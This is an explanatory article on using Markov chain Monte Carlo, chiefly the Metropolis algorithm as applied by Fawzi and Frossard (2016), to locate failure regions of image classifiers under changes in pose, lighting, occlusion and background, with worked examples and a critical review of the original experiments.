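# Using Markov chain Monte Carlo to find where a classifier fails under changes in pose, lighting, background and other nuisance factors

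## What are nuisance factors, and what is there to search for?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "7". Most classifiers are now neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples. Developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of pictures in a test set that they label correctly. Accuracy depends on what the test set contains. If it has no pictures of overturned school buses, accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier recognizes them.

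A nuisance factor is something that changes an image but not its correct label. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, give geometric distortion, occlusion and changes of illumination as examples. Camera angle and background are also nuisance factors. Fawzi and Frossard proposed searching through such changes for the ones that make a classifier fail, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples by a random walk.

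A handwritten 1, for example, remains a 1 when the page turns a little. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated a 1 and fed it to LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits. LeNet classified it correctly at small angles, but labeled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability for those wrong labels. A car seen from above is still a car, yet in *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found that Inception-v3, a Google network that correctly labels the front view of a school bus, fails when the same bus is flipped over or very close to the camera. A face still belongs to the same person when something covers part of it. Fawzi and Frossard imitated this by placing black rectangles on photographs.

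Let the original image be x and the setting of the nuisance factor be θ, such as a rotation of 75 degrees. Applying θ to x gives the altered image T_θ x. The nuisance space is the set of all settings under study. A failure region is a connected part of that space in which the classifier gives the wrong label. For LeNet and the handwritten 1, such a region begins at a rotation of about 60 degrees.

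All of this assumes that the label stays correct after the change. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a face covered by a large enough rectangle can't be identified, so the limits on θ are part of the definition, and an auditor has to check them.

### Producing the variation

The easiest method is to transform an existing photograph. An affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear a picture, takes six numbers. Adding a black rectangle takes four, two for each of two opposite corners, so the three rectangles that Fawzi and Frossard put on each face make a nuisance space of twelve dimensions. This method works on real photographs of anything, but it can't show the far side of a car that was photographed from one side, and no simple operation on a photograph will change the direction of the sunlight.

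Rendering avoids that problem. A graphics program computes the picture from a 3D model of the object, together with a camera, lights and a background, so x is the object and not a photograph of it. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) assembles 2,618 such models, covering 560 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and specifies each scene with nine numbers. However, somebody must find or build a good 3D model for every object, and some conditions are hard to render at all. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) gives snow as an example.

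Instead, they used a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text descriptions by removing noise in steps. For each pair of object class and condition, they trained a small add-on to the model. A single number sets how strongly the condition appears, from light snowfall to an object buried in snow. The generated pictures look realistic and need no 3D models, but they can stop showing the intended object when the number is too high, so the benchmark filters out such pictures.

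A less visible problem with generators is that one control may change two factors. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, notes that diffusion models separate factors less cleanly than hand-written scene programs do, and tests the consequence with a deliberately faulty program in which a shape's drawing style also altered its size. In the audit, the statistic for the effect of style on the classifier's errors rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while the statistic for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. The audit attributed to style what was partly an effect of size. Any search over θ has this problem, because it can only report the controls it varied.

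### Turning a scene into numbers, and saying which scenes matter

Some factors are naturally numbers, and others are easier to treat as a list of options. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) treated backgrounds as a list in *3DB*, a rendering tool for testing vision models, and downloaded 408 ready-made environments.

| Factor | As continuous numbers | As categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pose and camera | Azimuth, elevation, roll, distance from 1 to 8 units (Galella and colleagues) | Three camera angles (Sarkar) |
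| Light | Azimuth, elevation, power from 0.1 to 1 (Galella and colleagues) | Four directions, three intensities (Sarkar) |
| Background | Hue and saturation of a plain colour (Galella and colleagues) | 408 environments (Leclerc and colleagues); three levels of complexity (Sarkar) |

Whether a factor is a number or a category affects what a search can do. A small step in a numerical θ usually makes a small change in the picture. Categories such as the grey pier and the factory yard, two of the environments in 3DB, have no small step between them, and average accuracy was five times lower on the pier than in the yard. Angles need some care because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. Alcorn and colleagues handled this by replacing each of their three rotation angles with its cosine and sine, which turned six pose numbers into nine.

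An unrestricted search would soon return irrelevant failures, such as a digit shrunk to one pixel. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution that gives more weight to settings the auditor considers likely or relevant. For affine changes to digits, Fawzi and Frossard chose a bell-shaped prior centred on "no change", with a parameter α that makes the changes mild (α = 100), medium (50) or severe (10). This prior penalises changes in the image's appearance, so it can differ from image to image. For example, it permits large rotations of a round shape because they hardly alter it.

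For the covered faces, they made p(θ) proportional to exp(−O/σ²), where O is the number of blacked-out pixels, so that small rectangles are more likely than large ones. How much more likely depends on σ. With the printed value, σ = 2000, a fully blacked-out picture of 224 by 224 pixels would be only about one per cent less likely than an untouched one. They may have meant σ² = 2000.

Results from Alcorn and colleagues show how strongly a classifier's measured accuracy depends on the prior. They rendered 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, in 36 ordinary views each, and Inception-v3 labelled 83 per cent of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 77 per cent, so the artificial look of the renders was probably not a great obstacle. They then drew rotations and positions for the same objects uniformly from the full range visible to the camera, including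 upside-down and distant views, and the same network's share of correct labels for the median object fell to 3 per cent. Which figure is relevant depends on how often vehicles will appear at strange angles where the system is used, and experiments on the network cannot determine that. Galella and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, offering their ranges as a common frame for comparing models and not as a measure of robustness in use.

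### Confidence in the correct label

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, z_1 to z_K, where K is the number of classes. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest p_k. People call these numbers probabilities, but answers with p_k = 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time. Sensoy and colleagues point out that the exponential tends to inflate the largest p_k.

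True-class confidence is the softmax value for the correct label, p(correct label | T_θ x). The auditor knows the correct label because they started from a labelled image and changed only nuisance factors. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) compared true-class confidence with the largest softmax value, which is what people usually mean by a network's confidence. The largest value is often high for both right and wrong answers, so it separates them poorly. The classifier must be right when true-class confidence is above 1/2, because no other class can have as high a value. With K classes, a true-class confidence below 1/K means the answer must be wrong, because the values sum to one and some other class must therefore have more than 1/K.

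In between, the classifier can be right or wrong. For example, if there are ten classes and the correct one gets a probability of 0.3, the classifier is right when the other nine share the remaining 0.7 equally, but wrong when one of them gets 0.6.

A confident error is therefore a case of very low true-class confidence. When a classifier gives 0.97 to "snowplow" for a picture of a school bus, at most 0.03 is left for "school bus". Hesitation, where the probability spreads over several classes, also lowers true-class confidence, though often by less. A search for low true-class confidence can find both kinds of failure, but they can't be distinguished by that value alone, because a classifier that spread its probability evenly over about thirty classes would also give the correct class about 0.03. An auditor who wants only confident mistakes must also check the other softmax values.

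### Averages, and what they hide

Fawzi and Frossard define the average robustness of a classifier on one image as

μ(x) = E[p(correct label | T_θ x)], with θ drawn from the prior,

where E stands for the average over those draws. Averaging μ(x) over images drawn from the data gives the overall figure, ρ. Both lie between 0 and 1.

We can estimate μ(x) without a search by drawing N settings from the prior, applying each to the image and averaging the true-class confidences. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, the error is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ if N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²). An error of at most 0.05 with probability at least 95 per cent therefore requires 738 draws, regardless of the number of dimensions in the nuisance space.

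For ρ, the same bound applies to the number of images. Fawzi and Frossard also state a looser requirement for priors that are the same for every image, that the number of images times the number of settings per image must reach the bound. This cannot be right in general, because with one image and a million settings the estimate converges to μ for that image, which may be far from ρ. Their proof treats the results for different settings of one image as independent, although they all depend on that image.

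An average, however well estimated, leaves out where the failures are. Take three ten-class classifiers, one car and four equally likely settings, with invented true-class confidences:

| Setting | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye level, daylight | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Eye level, dusk | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| From above, daylight | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| From above, dusk | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
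| μ(x) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Classifier A is wrong only from above at dusk, B is wrong only at eye level at dusk, and C is never wrong. A is therefore a poor choice for a drone, and B for a delivery van. A tester who changes only the viewpoint or only the light will miss A's failure.

Real networks show the same thing. Galella and colleagues tested 20 of them on 5,000 random scenes per object and measured how much each of the nine scene numbers changed the score of the correct class relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. Two older networks, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, have almost identical accuracy on ImageNet (69.76 and 69.78 per cent) and match on the rendered scenes too, yet they differ markedly in sensitivity to background saturation and light power. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences in all 20 networks.

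Such sensitivities show which factors matter overall but may not reveal a narrow failure. Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 is generally very accurate on an orange at twofold zoom but fails at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. Averaging over all backgrounds would hide this failure.

### Three different questions

μ and ρ measure how well a classifier does on average, but there are stricter criteria. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) contrast the average loss over random changes with the worst loss over all permitted changes, and propose a middle course that tolerates errors on a small fixed share of changes, say 1%. C meets that standard, but A and B both fail it because each makes errors in a quarter of the settings, so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

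Another question is how small a change can break the classifier. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest combination of shifting, rotating and scaling that changes the label. It measures the size of a change by how much the image alters along the way, so that shifts in pixels and rotations in degrees can be compared. The algorithm spreads outward from the original image and stops at the first change of label. The failure point of Dünkel and colleagues applies the same idea to a single factor, such as the smallest amount of snow at which the classifier errs. The smallest change is useful as a safety margin, but it gives only one point on the edge of the nearest failure region. For the rotated 1, the search would stop at about 60 degrees, before reaching the angles at which LeNet classifies it as a 5.

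MCMC addresses the remaining question of which settings break the classifier and how they are distributed. Fawzi and Frossard wanted to sample each setting in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by the probability the classifier gives to wrong labels there. They chose the Metropolis algorithm, an MCMC method that produces such samples without first mapping the whole space. For classifier A, about 94 per cent of the samples would fall on "from above, dusk", and for B the same share would fall on "eye level, dusk". C makes no errors, but a quarter of its samples would still fall on each setting, because the sampling favours low confidence in the correct label, which leads to a wrong label only in extreme cases.

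## How does a Markov chain find the settings where confidence falls?

Fawzi and Frossard derived their target distribution from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an error at a given setting into the probability of a setting given an error. Suppose a classifier picked its label at random, using its softmax values as the probabilities. At setting θ it would err with probability 1 − p(correct label | T_θ x), so the density of θ given an error is

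p(θ | error, x) = (1 − p(correct label | T_θ x)) · p(θ) / Z

Here Z is the overall probability of an error when θ comes from the prior. Dividing by Z makes the density integrate to one. Since μ(x) is the average true-class confidence over the same prior, Z = 1 − μ(x).

Real classifiers don't pick labels at random, so some of the samples are images that the classifier labels correctly. Fawzi and Frossard discarded those afterwards and showed only images that the classifier got wrong.

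In an invented example, a camera moves around a car, and a classifier must answer "car" or "van". The only nuisance factor is the camera's azimuth, its angle around the car, with 0° at the front. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0° and standard deviation 30°, which puts about 95% of the settings within 60° of the front. The classifier's confidence in the true class, "car", is 0.10 between 60° and 75° and 0.99 everywhere else. With only two classes, a confidence of 0.10 means the classifier answers "van", so this band is a failure region.

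| Azimuth | Share of prior | 1 − confidence | Product | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to 75° | 1.65% | 0.90 | 0.0149 | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 98.35% | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 40% |

The products add up to Z = 0.0247, so the average μ is 0.975. The classifier looks excellent by that measure, but 60% of the samples from the target distribution would lie in a band that contains less than 2% of the prior probability.

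### The random walk, step by step

Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published their algorithm in 1953 for a problem in physics. Here it uses f(θ), the product of 1 − confidence and the prior density at settings θ, and runs as follows.

1. Start at any setting θ where f(θ) is above zero.
2. Propose a new setting θ′ by adding a random step to θ. Fawzi and Frossard draw the step from a normal distribution centred on zero.
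3. Apply θ′ to the image, run the classifier and compute the acceptance ratio f(θ′)/f(θ).
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is no larger than the ratio, move to θ′. Otherwise stay at θ and record θ once more.
5. Go back to step 2.

The recorded settings form a Markov chain, which means that the next setting depends only on the current one. Each step costs one run of the classifier, because the program can keep the value of f(θ) from the step before. A short run on the car might look like this:

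| Current | Proposed | Ratio | u | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35° | 0.54 | 0.31 | 35° |
| 35° | 80° | 0.06 | 0.72 | 35° |
| 35° | 50° | 0.49 | 0.40 | 50° |
| 50° | 62° | 43 | 0.85 | 62° |
| 62° | 50° | 0.02 | 0.58 | 62° |
| 62° | 70° | 0.56 | 0.12 | 70° |

The move from 50° to 62° raises 1 − confidence 90-fold, from 0.01 to 0.90, and multiplies the prior density by 0.47. The ratio is therefore about 43, so the chain always accepts this move when step 2 proposes it. It accepts the reverse move about 2% of the time when that is proposed. In this example, the chain accepts every proposal that lands in the band, even one from 0° to 75°, where the prior density is 23 times lower but the ratio is still about 4.

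The chain therefore accepts every proposed move into the band and then stays there for a long time. Repeated entries in the record bring the band's share of the samples to 60%, so deleting duplicates would change the distribution.

### Why nobody needs to know Z

Step 3 uses f and not the true density f/Z. Dividing both f(θ′) and f(θ) by Z leaves their ratio unchanged, so the algorithm never has to compute Z. Z would be easy to find for a single azimuth by adding up f over a fine grid. But the three rectangles on a face take twelve numbers to describe, and a grid of only ten values per number would need a trillion runs of the classifier.

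Other methods can also produce samples without the missing constant, and knowing its value wouldn't be enough to determine where the samples should lie. The missing constant is therefore not the reason for using a Markov chain. Robert and Wu (2020), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods, a survey with some frequent misunderstandings*, list the belief that it is among those misunderstandings.

The samples show where the classifier does badly, but they don't give the average probability of an error, μ, because μ cancels from every step of the chain. An auditor who wants μ needs a separate estimate, for instance from independent draws from the prior.

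### Detailed balance

This procedure produces the target distribution because, once the chains follow the target, moves between any two azimuths balance. If a million chains are spread over the azimuths as the target requires, the number near each azimuth is proportional to f. Leaving out the constant that both prior densities share, f is 0.0025 at 50° and 0.106 at 62°. The normal step is symmetric, so a chain at 50° proposes 62° as often as a chain at 62° proposes 50°. The chains at 50° always accept, and those at 62° accept with probability 0.0234. The number of moves is therefore proportional to 0.0025 × 1 in one direction and 0.106 × 0.0234 in the other, and these are equal up to rounding.

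This equality, called detailed balance, holds for every pair of settings. Let q(b | a) be the density with which a chain at a proposes b. The traffic from a to b is proportional to

f(a) · q(b | a) · min(1, f(b)/f(a)) = q(b | a) · min(f(a), f(b))

If q(b | a) = q(a | b), swapping a and b doesn't change the right-hand side, so as many chains move from b to a as from a to b. Each setting therefore loses as many chains as it gains, and the distribution of chains across settings stays the same.

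That proves only that chains already following the target will keep following it. A single chain starting at 10° must first run until its position no longer depends on where it started. This requires proposals that can reach every part of the target. Normal steps can do so in principle, but they may take longer than the auditor has. The usual precaution is to discard the first part of the record, called the burn-in. Robert and Wu warn that the number of steps needed can be several orders of magnitude more than the available computing power allows.

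### Proposals for angles, limits and lists

W. K. Hastings extended the algorithm in 1970 to proposals that favour one direction over the other. The acceptance ratio becomes

f(θ′) q(θ | θ′) / (f(θ) q(θ′ | θ))

With this ratio, the traffic from a to b is min(f(a) q(b | a), f(b) q(a | b)), which is again the same in both directions. The extra factor corrects for moves that are more likely to be proposed than their reverse. Fawzi and Frossard give this general Metropolis–Hastings formula, although their symmetric steps don't need it. An auditor may need it, depending on how the proposals handle the limits of each nuisance factor.

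If the power of a light can range from 0.1 to 1, a normally distributed step from 0.95 will often land above 1. The simplest solution is to give such settings a prior of zero, so that the chain rejects them and records 0.95 again. Another is to reflect the proposal at the boundary, so that 1.04 becomes 0.96. Both methods keep the proposals symmetric.

Unlike reflection, redrawing until the proposal falls inside the range needs a correction. At the limit, half of all draws fall outside, so redrawing doubles the density of the proposals inside, while far from the limits it changes nothing. Without the correction, settings at the limit would appear about half as often as they should. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Individualized Treatment-Response Curves* (2016) uses both kinds of proposal and notes that the reflected one is symmetric and the redrawn one is not.

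A further option is to stretch the range from a to b onto the whole number line with the logit function, take a normal step there and convert the result back. *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT* (2026) proposes bounded quantities in this way. The proposal never leaves the range, but equal steps on the stretched line are small steps near the limits, so the chain must multiply the ratio f(θ′)/f(θ) by

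(θ′ − a)(b − θ′) / ((θ − a)(b − θ))

This factor is 0.21 for a move from a light power of 0.55 to 0.95. A program that left it out would report far too many very dim and very bright scenes, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier is weak in those conditions.

For an angle, the program can wrap the proposal around the circle, so that a step of 5° from 359° leads to 4°. Symmetric steps then stay symmetric, and *Physical modelling of galaxy clusters and Bayesian inference in astrophysics* (2019) points out that the chain can always move either way. The program can also draw the new angle from a von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve on a circle, centred on the current angle. Neither method is needed in the car example, where the prior is almost zero by 180°, but they matter when the prior treats all directions alike. Under such a prior, drawing the elevation uniformly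 in degrees would put the camera too often near the point straight above the object. Cowan (2025), in *Monte Carlo Techniques*, gives the standard remedy, which amounts to making the sine of the elevation uniform.

For a list such as the 408 backgrounds of 3DB, the chain can propose any of the other 407 with equal probability. These proposals are symmetric, but most lead to an unrelated scene. An auditor may prefer to link each background to similar ones and propose only among those neighbours. Suppose a pier has three neighbours, including a beach, and the beach has ten, including the pier. The chain proposes the beach from the pier with probability 1/3 and the pier from the beach with probability 1/10, so a move from pier to beach needs a correction factor of 0.3. Without this correction, backgrounds with more neighbours would appear too often.

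One chain can cover both azimuth and background by choosing at random, at each step, which of the two to change. When all factors are numbers, one normally distributed step can change them all together. Fawzi and Frossard do this with the same standard deviation for every coordinate. That suits the corners of rectangles, whose coordinates share a unit, but a step of 5 is small for an angle in degrees and too large to be useful for a light whose maximum power is 1. Cowan suggests making the covariance of the steps proportional to that of the target distribution, so that each factor moves on its own scale.

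### Does the chain beat independent draws?

Fawzi and Frossard state that the Metropolis method is much more efficient than drawing independently from the prior and accepting or rejecting each draw, and that it is efficient even when μ(x) is close to 1. They illustrate the sampler on a shifted digit, where the samples gather where the target density is high, but they don't compare the two methods' efficiency. The car example allows that comparison.

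Rejection sampling, the rival method, draws an azimuth from the prior, runs the classifier and keeps the azimuth with probability 1 − confidence. The kept azimuths are independent and follow the target distribution exactly. On average, a fraction Z of the draws is kept, so each sample takes 1/Z draws, or about 40 here. The corresponding theorem in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) requires a known upper bound on the ratio of target to proposal. Such a bound is often hard to find, but here it is known because 1 − confidence can't exceed 1.

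The chain produces a recorded setting at every step. Physically Based Rendering's *Metropolis Sampling*, a chapter from a textbook on computer graphics, presents this as an advantage, since rejection sampling can wait arbitrarily long for its next sample. However, six consecutive entries of 62° tell the auditor little more than one. The autocorrelation time measures the loss:

τ = 1 + 2(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + …)

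where c_k is the correlation between entries k steps apart. A long run of N steps estimates an average about as precisely as N/τ independent samples. τ depends on what one averages, and here the natural choice is whether or not the setting lies in the band. The chain therefore wins if τ is below 40.

We can calculate τ exactly for a version of Metropolis–Hastings that proposes a new azimuth from the prior at every step, regardless of the current one. From outside the band, the chain enters with probability 0.0165 per step. From inside, it proposes to leave with probability 0.9835 and accepts with probability 0.01/0.90, so it leaves with probability 0.0109. The correlation between successive steps is therefore 1 − 0.0165 − 0.0109, or about 0.973, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step. This gives τ = 72. The chain draws from the same prior as rejection sampling but does worse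 because it stays at the same azimuth for long stretches.

Any advantage must therefore come from local steps, which have no such simple formula. But for every chain that satisfies detailed balance, τ is at least (1 + c_1)/(1 − c_1), and c_1 can be calculated from how often the chain crosses the edge of the band.

| Method | Classifier runs per independent sample |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling from the prior | 40 |
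| Chain with proposals from the prior | 72 |
| Chain with normal steps, standard deviation 5° | at least 220 |
| Chain with normal steps, standard deviation 60° | at least 22 |

With steps of 60°, the true number of steps per independent sample is probably only a little above 22, because steps of that size also move the chain quickly through the region outside the band. So a well-tuned chain is more efficient than rejection sampling by a factor of less than two in this example, before counting the burn-in, and a badly tuned one is less efficient by a factor of more than five. A run of 1,000 steps, the length Fawzi and Frossard used for faces, would be equivalent to about 45 independent samples with the well-tuned chain and fewer than five with the badly tuned one.

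The proportion of accepted proposals doesn't measure this directly. The chain with 5° steps accepts about three quarters of its proposals because each step changes little, while the chain with 60° steps accepts under a third. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas recommend an acceptance rate of around one half in problems with few dimensions and one quarter in problems with many. The first figure comes from a normal target, for which they give a best rate of 0.44 and a matching step variance of 2.4, though by their own formula 2.4 must be the standard deviation to give that rate. Their advice assumes a target with a single smooth peak, but the car's target has a sharp-edged band beside a broad hill.

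### When independent draws become too expensive

Rejection sampling becomes less efficient as μ approaches 1. If Z is one in a hundred thousand, each sample takes an average of 100,000 runs of the classifier. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019), which deals with the same problem in engineering, warns of the huge amount of computation needed when failures are improbable. How the chain behaves in such a case depends on why μ is so high.

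If the classifier's confidence outside the band is 0.9999 instead of 0.99, over 99% of the target lies inside the band. Once the chain enters the band, it almost never leaves, and it needs only a moderate number of 10° steps to cover the 15° interval. The chain has to find the band only once, while rejection sampling has to find it again for every sample, at 67 draws each. If the band were a thousand times less likely under the prior but just as wide, rejection sampling would need about a thousand times as many draws, while the number of steps the chain needs per sample inside the band would hardly change. This part of Fawzi and Frossard's claim is correct. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (Gideoni and Gal, 2026) similarly describes MCMC as a local, sequential form of rejection sampling that can work with a poor proposal but needs several steps per independent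 sample.

Finding the band the first time may still be slow. In the example, confidence stays at 0.99 up to 60°, so the acceptance ratio doesn't favour steps towards the band, and the chain moves according to the prior alone until a proposal happens to land there. If confidence fell gradually from 40° onwards, the ratio would favour those steps. The chain's advantage also depends on there being only one band. If there are several far apart, the chain may stay in the first one it finds, and this problem requires other samplers.

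Adding nuisance factors slows the chain, but it doesn't slow rejection sampling if μ stays the same. Rejection sampling accepts a fraction 1 − μ of its draws whatever the number of dimensions, so it needs the same number of draws on average in any two nuisance spaces with the same μ. This differs from the usual problem in many dimensions, where rejection sampling accepts almost nothing and textbooks often recommend MCMC instead. For an idealised target made of d independent and identical factors, Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas find that the variance of the chain's steps must shrink in proportion to 1/d, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d. The chain can do worse than this on failure regions. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) cites an earlier observation that the original Metropolis algorithm produces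 very highly correlated states when it samples failures in many dimensions.

Fawzi and Frossard's efficiency claim therefore holds for some images and not for others. The highest average robustness they report for any network is 0.96, and rejection sampling would need 25 draws per sample for an image with that value. Many chains would be little or no more efficient. Single images can have a much higher μ than the average, and a chain may be worth using for those. An auditor can check which case applies by estimating μ(x) from a few hundred independent draws before starting a chain.

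### How small doubts dilute the target

Even a perfect sampler can return few failures, because the target may give them little probability. Suppose the classifier in the example instead fails only beyond 112° on one side, a region with about 0.01% of the prior, and its confidence is still 0.10 there and 0.99 elsewhere. The failure region contributes 0.90 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 to Z, and the rest contributes 0.01 × 0.9999, or about 0.01, so under 1% of the samples fall in the failure region. The other samples show a car from ordinary angles, and the classifier labels them correctly with 99% confidence.

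Each of those ordinary settings has a tiny weight, but there are so many that their combined weight is a hundred times that of the failures. With these confidences, a failure region must contain about 1.1% of the prior to receive half of the samples.

Sampling from the target distribution still helps, since failures are about 89 times more common among its samples than among draws from the prior. But 1,000 independent samples would contain only about nine failures, and a chain of 1,000 steps is equivalent to far fewer independent samples. Discarding the correctly labelled images afterwards, as Fawzi and Frossard did, leaves only failures but doesn't reduce the computation needed to find them.

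If the auditor is looking only for wrong labels, the weighting makes rejection sampling less efficient. Drawing azimuths from the prior and keeping every one with a wrong label takes 10,000 runs per failure. Rejection sampling from the error-weighted target and then checking the labels takes about 11,000, because it discards a tenth of the real failures.

The amount of dilution depends on how confident the classifier is when it is right, which has little to do with which answers it gets right. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by the same positive number changes its softmax values but not its labels. If a developer doubles the scores in this two-class example, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.9999 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.012. The share of samples in the failure region then rises from 0.9% to 49%, although the classifier makes the same mistakes. Two classifiers that give the same answers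 can therefore produce very different collections of samples, unless the auditor first puts their confidences on a common scale or chooses a target that gives small doubts less weight.

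## What did the first experiments find?

Fawzi and Frossard presented their method at the British Machine Vision Conference in September 2016, with experiments on handwritten digits, photographs and faces. For the digits and photographs, they used independent draws to estimate ρ, the average robustness over many images, and used the Metropolis sampler only to find examples of errors. For the faces, they showed examples but gave no score.

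| | Digits | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Eight small networks | Four ImageNet networks | VGG-Face |
| Change | Affine | Smooth local distortion | Three black rectangles |
| Numbers in θ | 6 | 2 per control point | 12 |
| Images in the average (M) | 1,000 | 200 | No average |
| Settings per image (N) | 1,000 | 100 | No average |

### Handwritten digits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten numerals. The first two classifiers were convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time. CNN-1 has one hidden layer and CNN-2 has two. Fawzi and Frossard then tried adding dropout, data augmentation and a spatial transformer. Dropout switches off units at random during training, here with probability one half in the last layer. Data augmentation slightly shifted a random tenth of the training pictures. A spatial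 transformer is a small network that computes six numbers from each picture and uses them to shift, turn or stretch it before classification.

The prior, a normal distribution centred on "no change", measures the size of a change by

d² = (θ − 1)ᵀ G (θ − 1)

where 1 stands for the identity, the transformation that leaves the picture as it is, and the 6-by-6 matrix G describes how quickly the image changes as the six numbers move away from it. The main paper gives the covariance as (αG)⁻¹, which makes the density proportional to exp(−αd²/2), but the supplement has exp(−αd²). Anyone repeating the experiment has to settle which is right, because α = 100 in the first formula describes the same prior as α = 50 in the second. The scores for those two values of α differ by up to 0.14.

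| Network and measure | Plain | + dropout | + data augmentation | + spatial transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1, test error | 1.26% | 0.88% | 1.04% | 0.93% |
| CNN-1, ρ for mild changes (α = 100) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CNN-1, ρ for medium changes (α = 50) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CNN-1, ρ for severe changes (α = 10) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| CNN-2, test error | 1.16% | 0.68% | 1.09% | 0.79% |
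| CNN-2, ρ for mild changes (α = 100) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CNN-2, ρ for medium changes (α = 50) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CNN-2, ρ for severe changes (α = 10) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Dropout cut CNN-1's test error from 1.26% to 0.88%, which is 38 fewer mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits, but the network's robustness to mild changes stayed at 0.90. Fawzi and Frossard conclude that test accuracy and robustness are different properties. That is plausible, but their robustness score, ρ, averages confidences and doesn't count errors. Dropout might have made the network right more often on altered digits but less confident when right, and the two effects could cancel in the average. The paper doesn't report the share of altered digits that each network labelled correctly, which would show whether this happened.

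The paper also states that data augmentation lowered test accuracy, which is true only in comparison with the dropout networks. Their error was 0.88% for CNN-1 and 0.68% for CNN-2, and with augmentation it was 1.04% and 1.09%. The plain networks had higher errors, 1.26% and 1.16%. The statement is therefore correct only if "+ data augmentation" means a network with both dropout and augmentation. The plus signs suggest this, but the text introduces all three additions as modifications of the baseline networks. The ambiguity hardly affects the conclusion about robustness, because augmentation raised CNN-1's score for medium changes to 0.85 from 0.76 or 0.77, depending on which network it is compared with.

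The second hidden layer also helped. CNN-2 scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than CNN-1 in the plain versions. Fawzi and Frossard had already found in *Manitest* that invariance increases with depth. But with a spatial transformer, the two networks scored the same for mild and medium changes and differed by 0.01 for severe ones. The extra layer may have helped mainly with variation that the transformer removes.

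The paper gives one result per network and doesn't mention repeated training from different random starts. None of these figures therefore measures variation between training runs, which may explain some of the smaller differences.

The best network, CNN-2 with a spatial transformer, has an average score of 0.96 for mild changes. Fawzi and Frossard describe scores like this as correct classification with confidence above 90%, but an average of 0.96 can also mean near-certainty on most altered digits and complete failure on a few. In their samples, small transformations of a 2 did lead the network to label it 7, 8 or 3, and the errors took many different forms. Fawzi and Frossard judge that a person would read most of these digits easily, but they didn't test this with viewers. The lack of a test matters more for the severe changes, where a low score could partly reflect digits that nobody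 could read.

The pictures they show were chosen at random from the samples the network got wrong. They first removed the samples it labelled correctly, but don't say how many there were. The number could be large, because samples that the network labels correctly with slightly less than full confidence can make up much of the target distribution.

### Photographs

The second experiment used four networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Fawzi and Frossard laid a regular grid of control points over each photograph and moved every point by a random amount, which stretched some parts of the picture and shrank others. Their prior over these movements is a normal distribution with mean zero, in which neighbouring points tend to move together. Without that correlation, the picture would look shredded. They don't give the number of control points or the typical size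 of the movements, so a reader can't rebuild the prior from the text.

| Network | ρ |
|---|---|
| VGG-CNN-S | 0.62 |
| VGG-16 | 0.68 |
| VGG-19 | 0.68 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.67 |

They concluded from these scores that leading networks are only mildly robust, with confidence below 70% even for fairly small distortions. But the paper gives no score for the undistorted photographs, and ImageNet networks make many mistakes on those too. Galella and colleagues list an accuracy of 69.78% for a version of GoogLeNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If a network's softmax values matched its real chances of being right, its average true-class confidence couldn't exceed its accuracy. A score of 0.67 is therefore close to what GoogLeNet might get with no distortion, unless the 200 photographs were easier than usual. The paper doesn't explain how the authors chose them. The digit scores don't have this problem,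 because those networks get about 99% of unaltered digits right.

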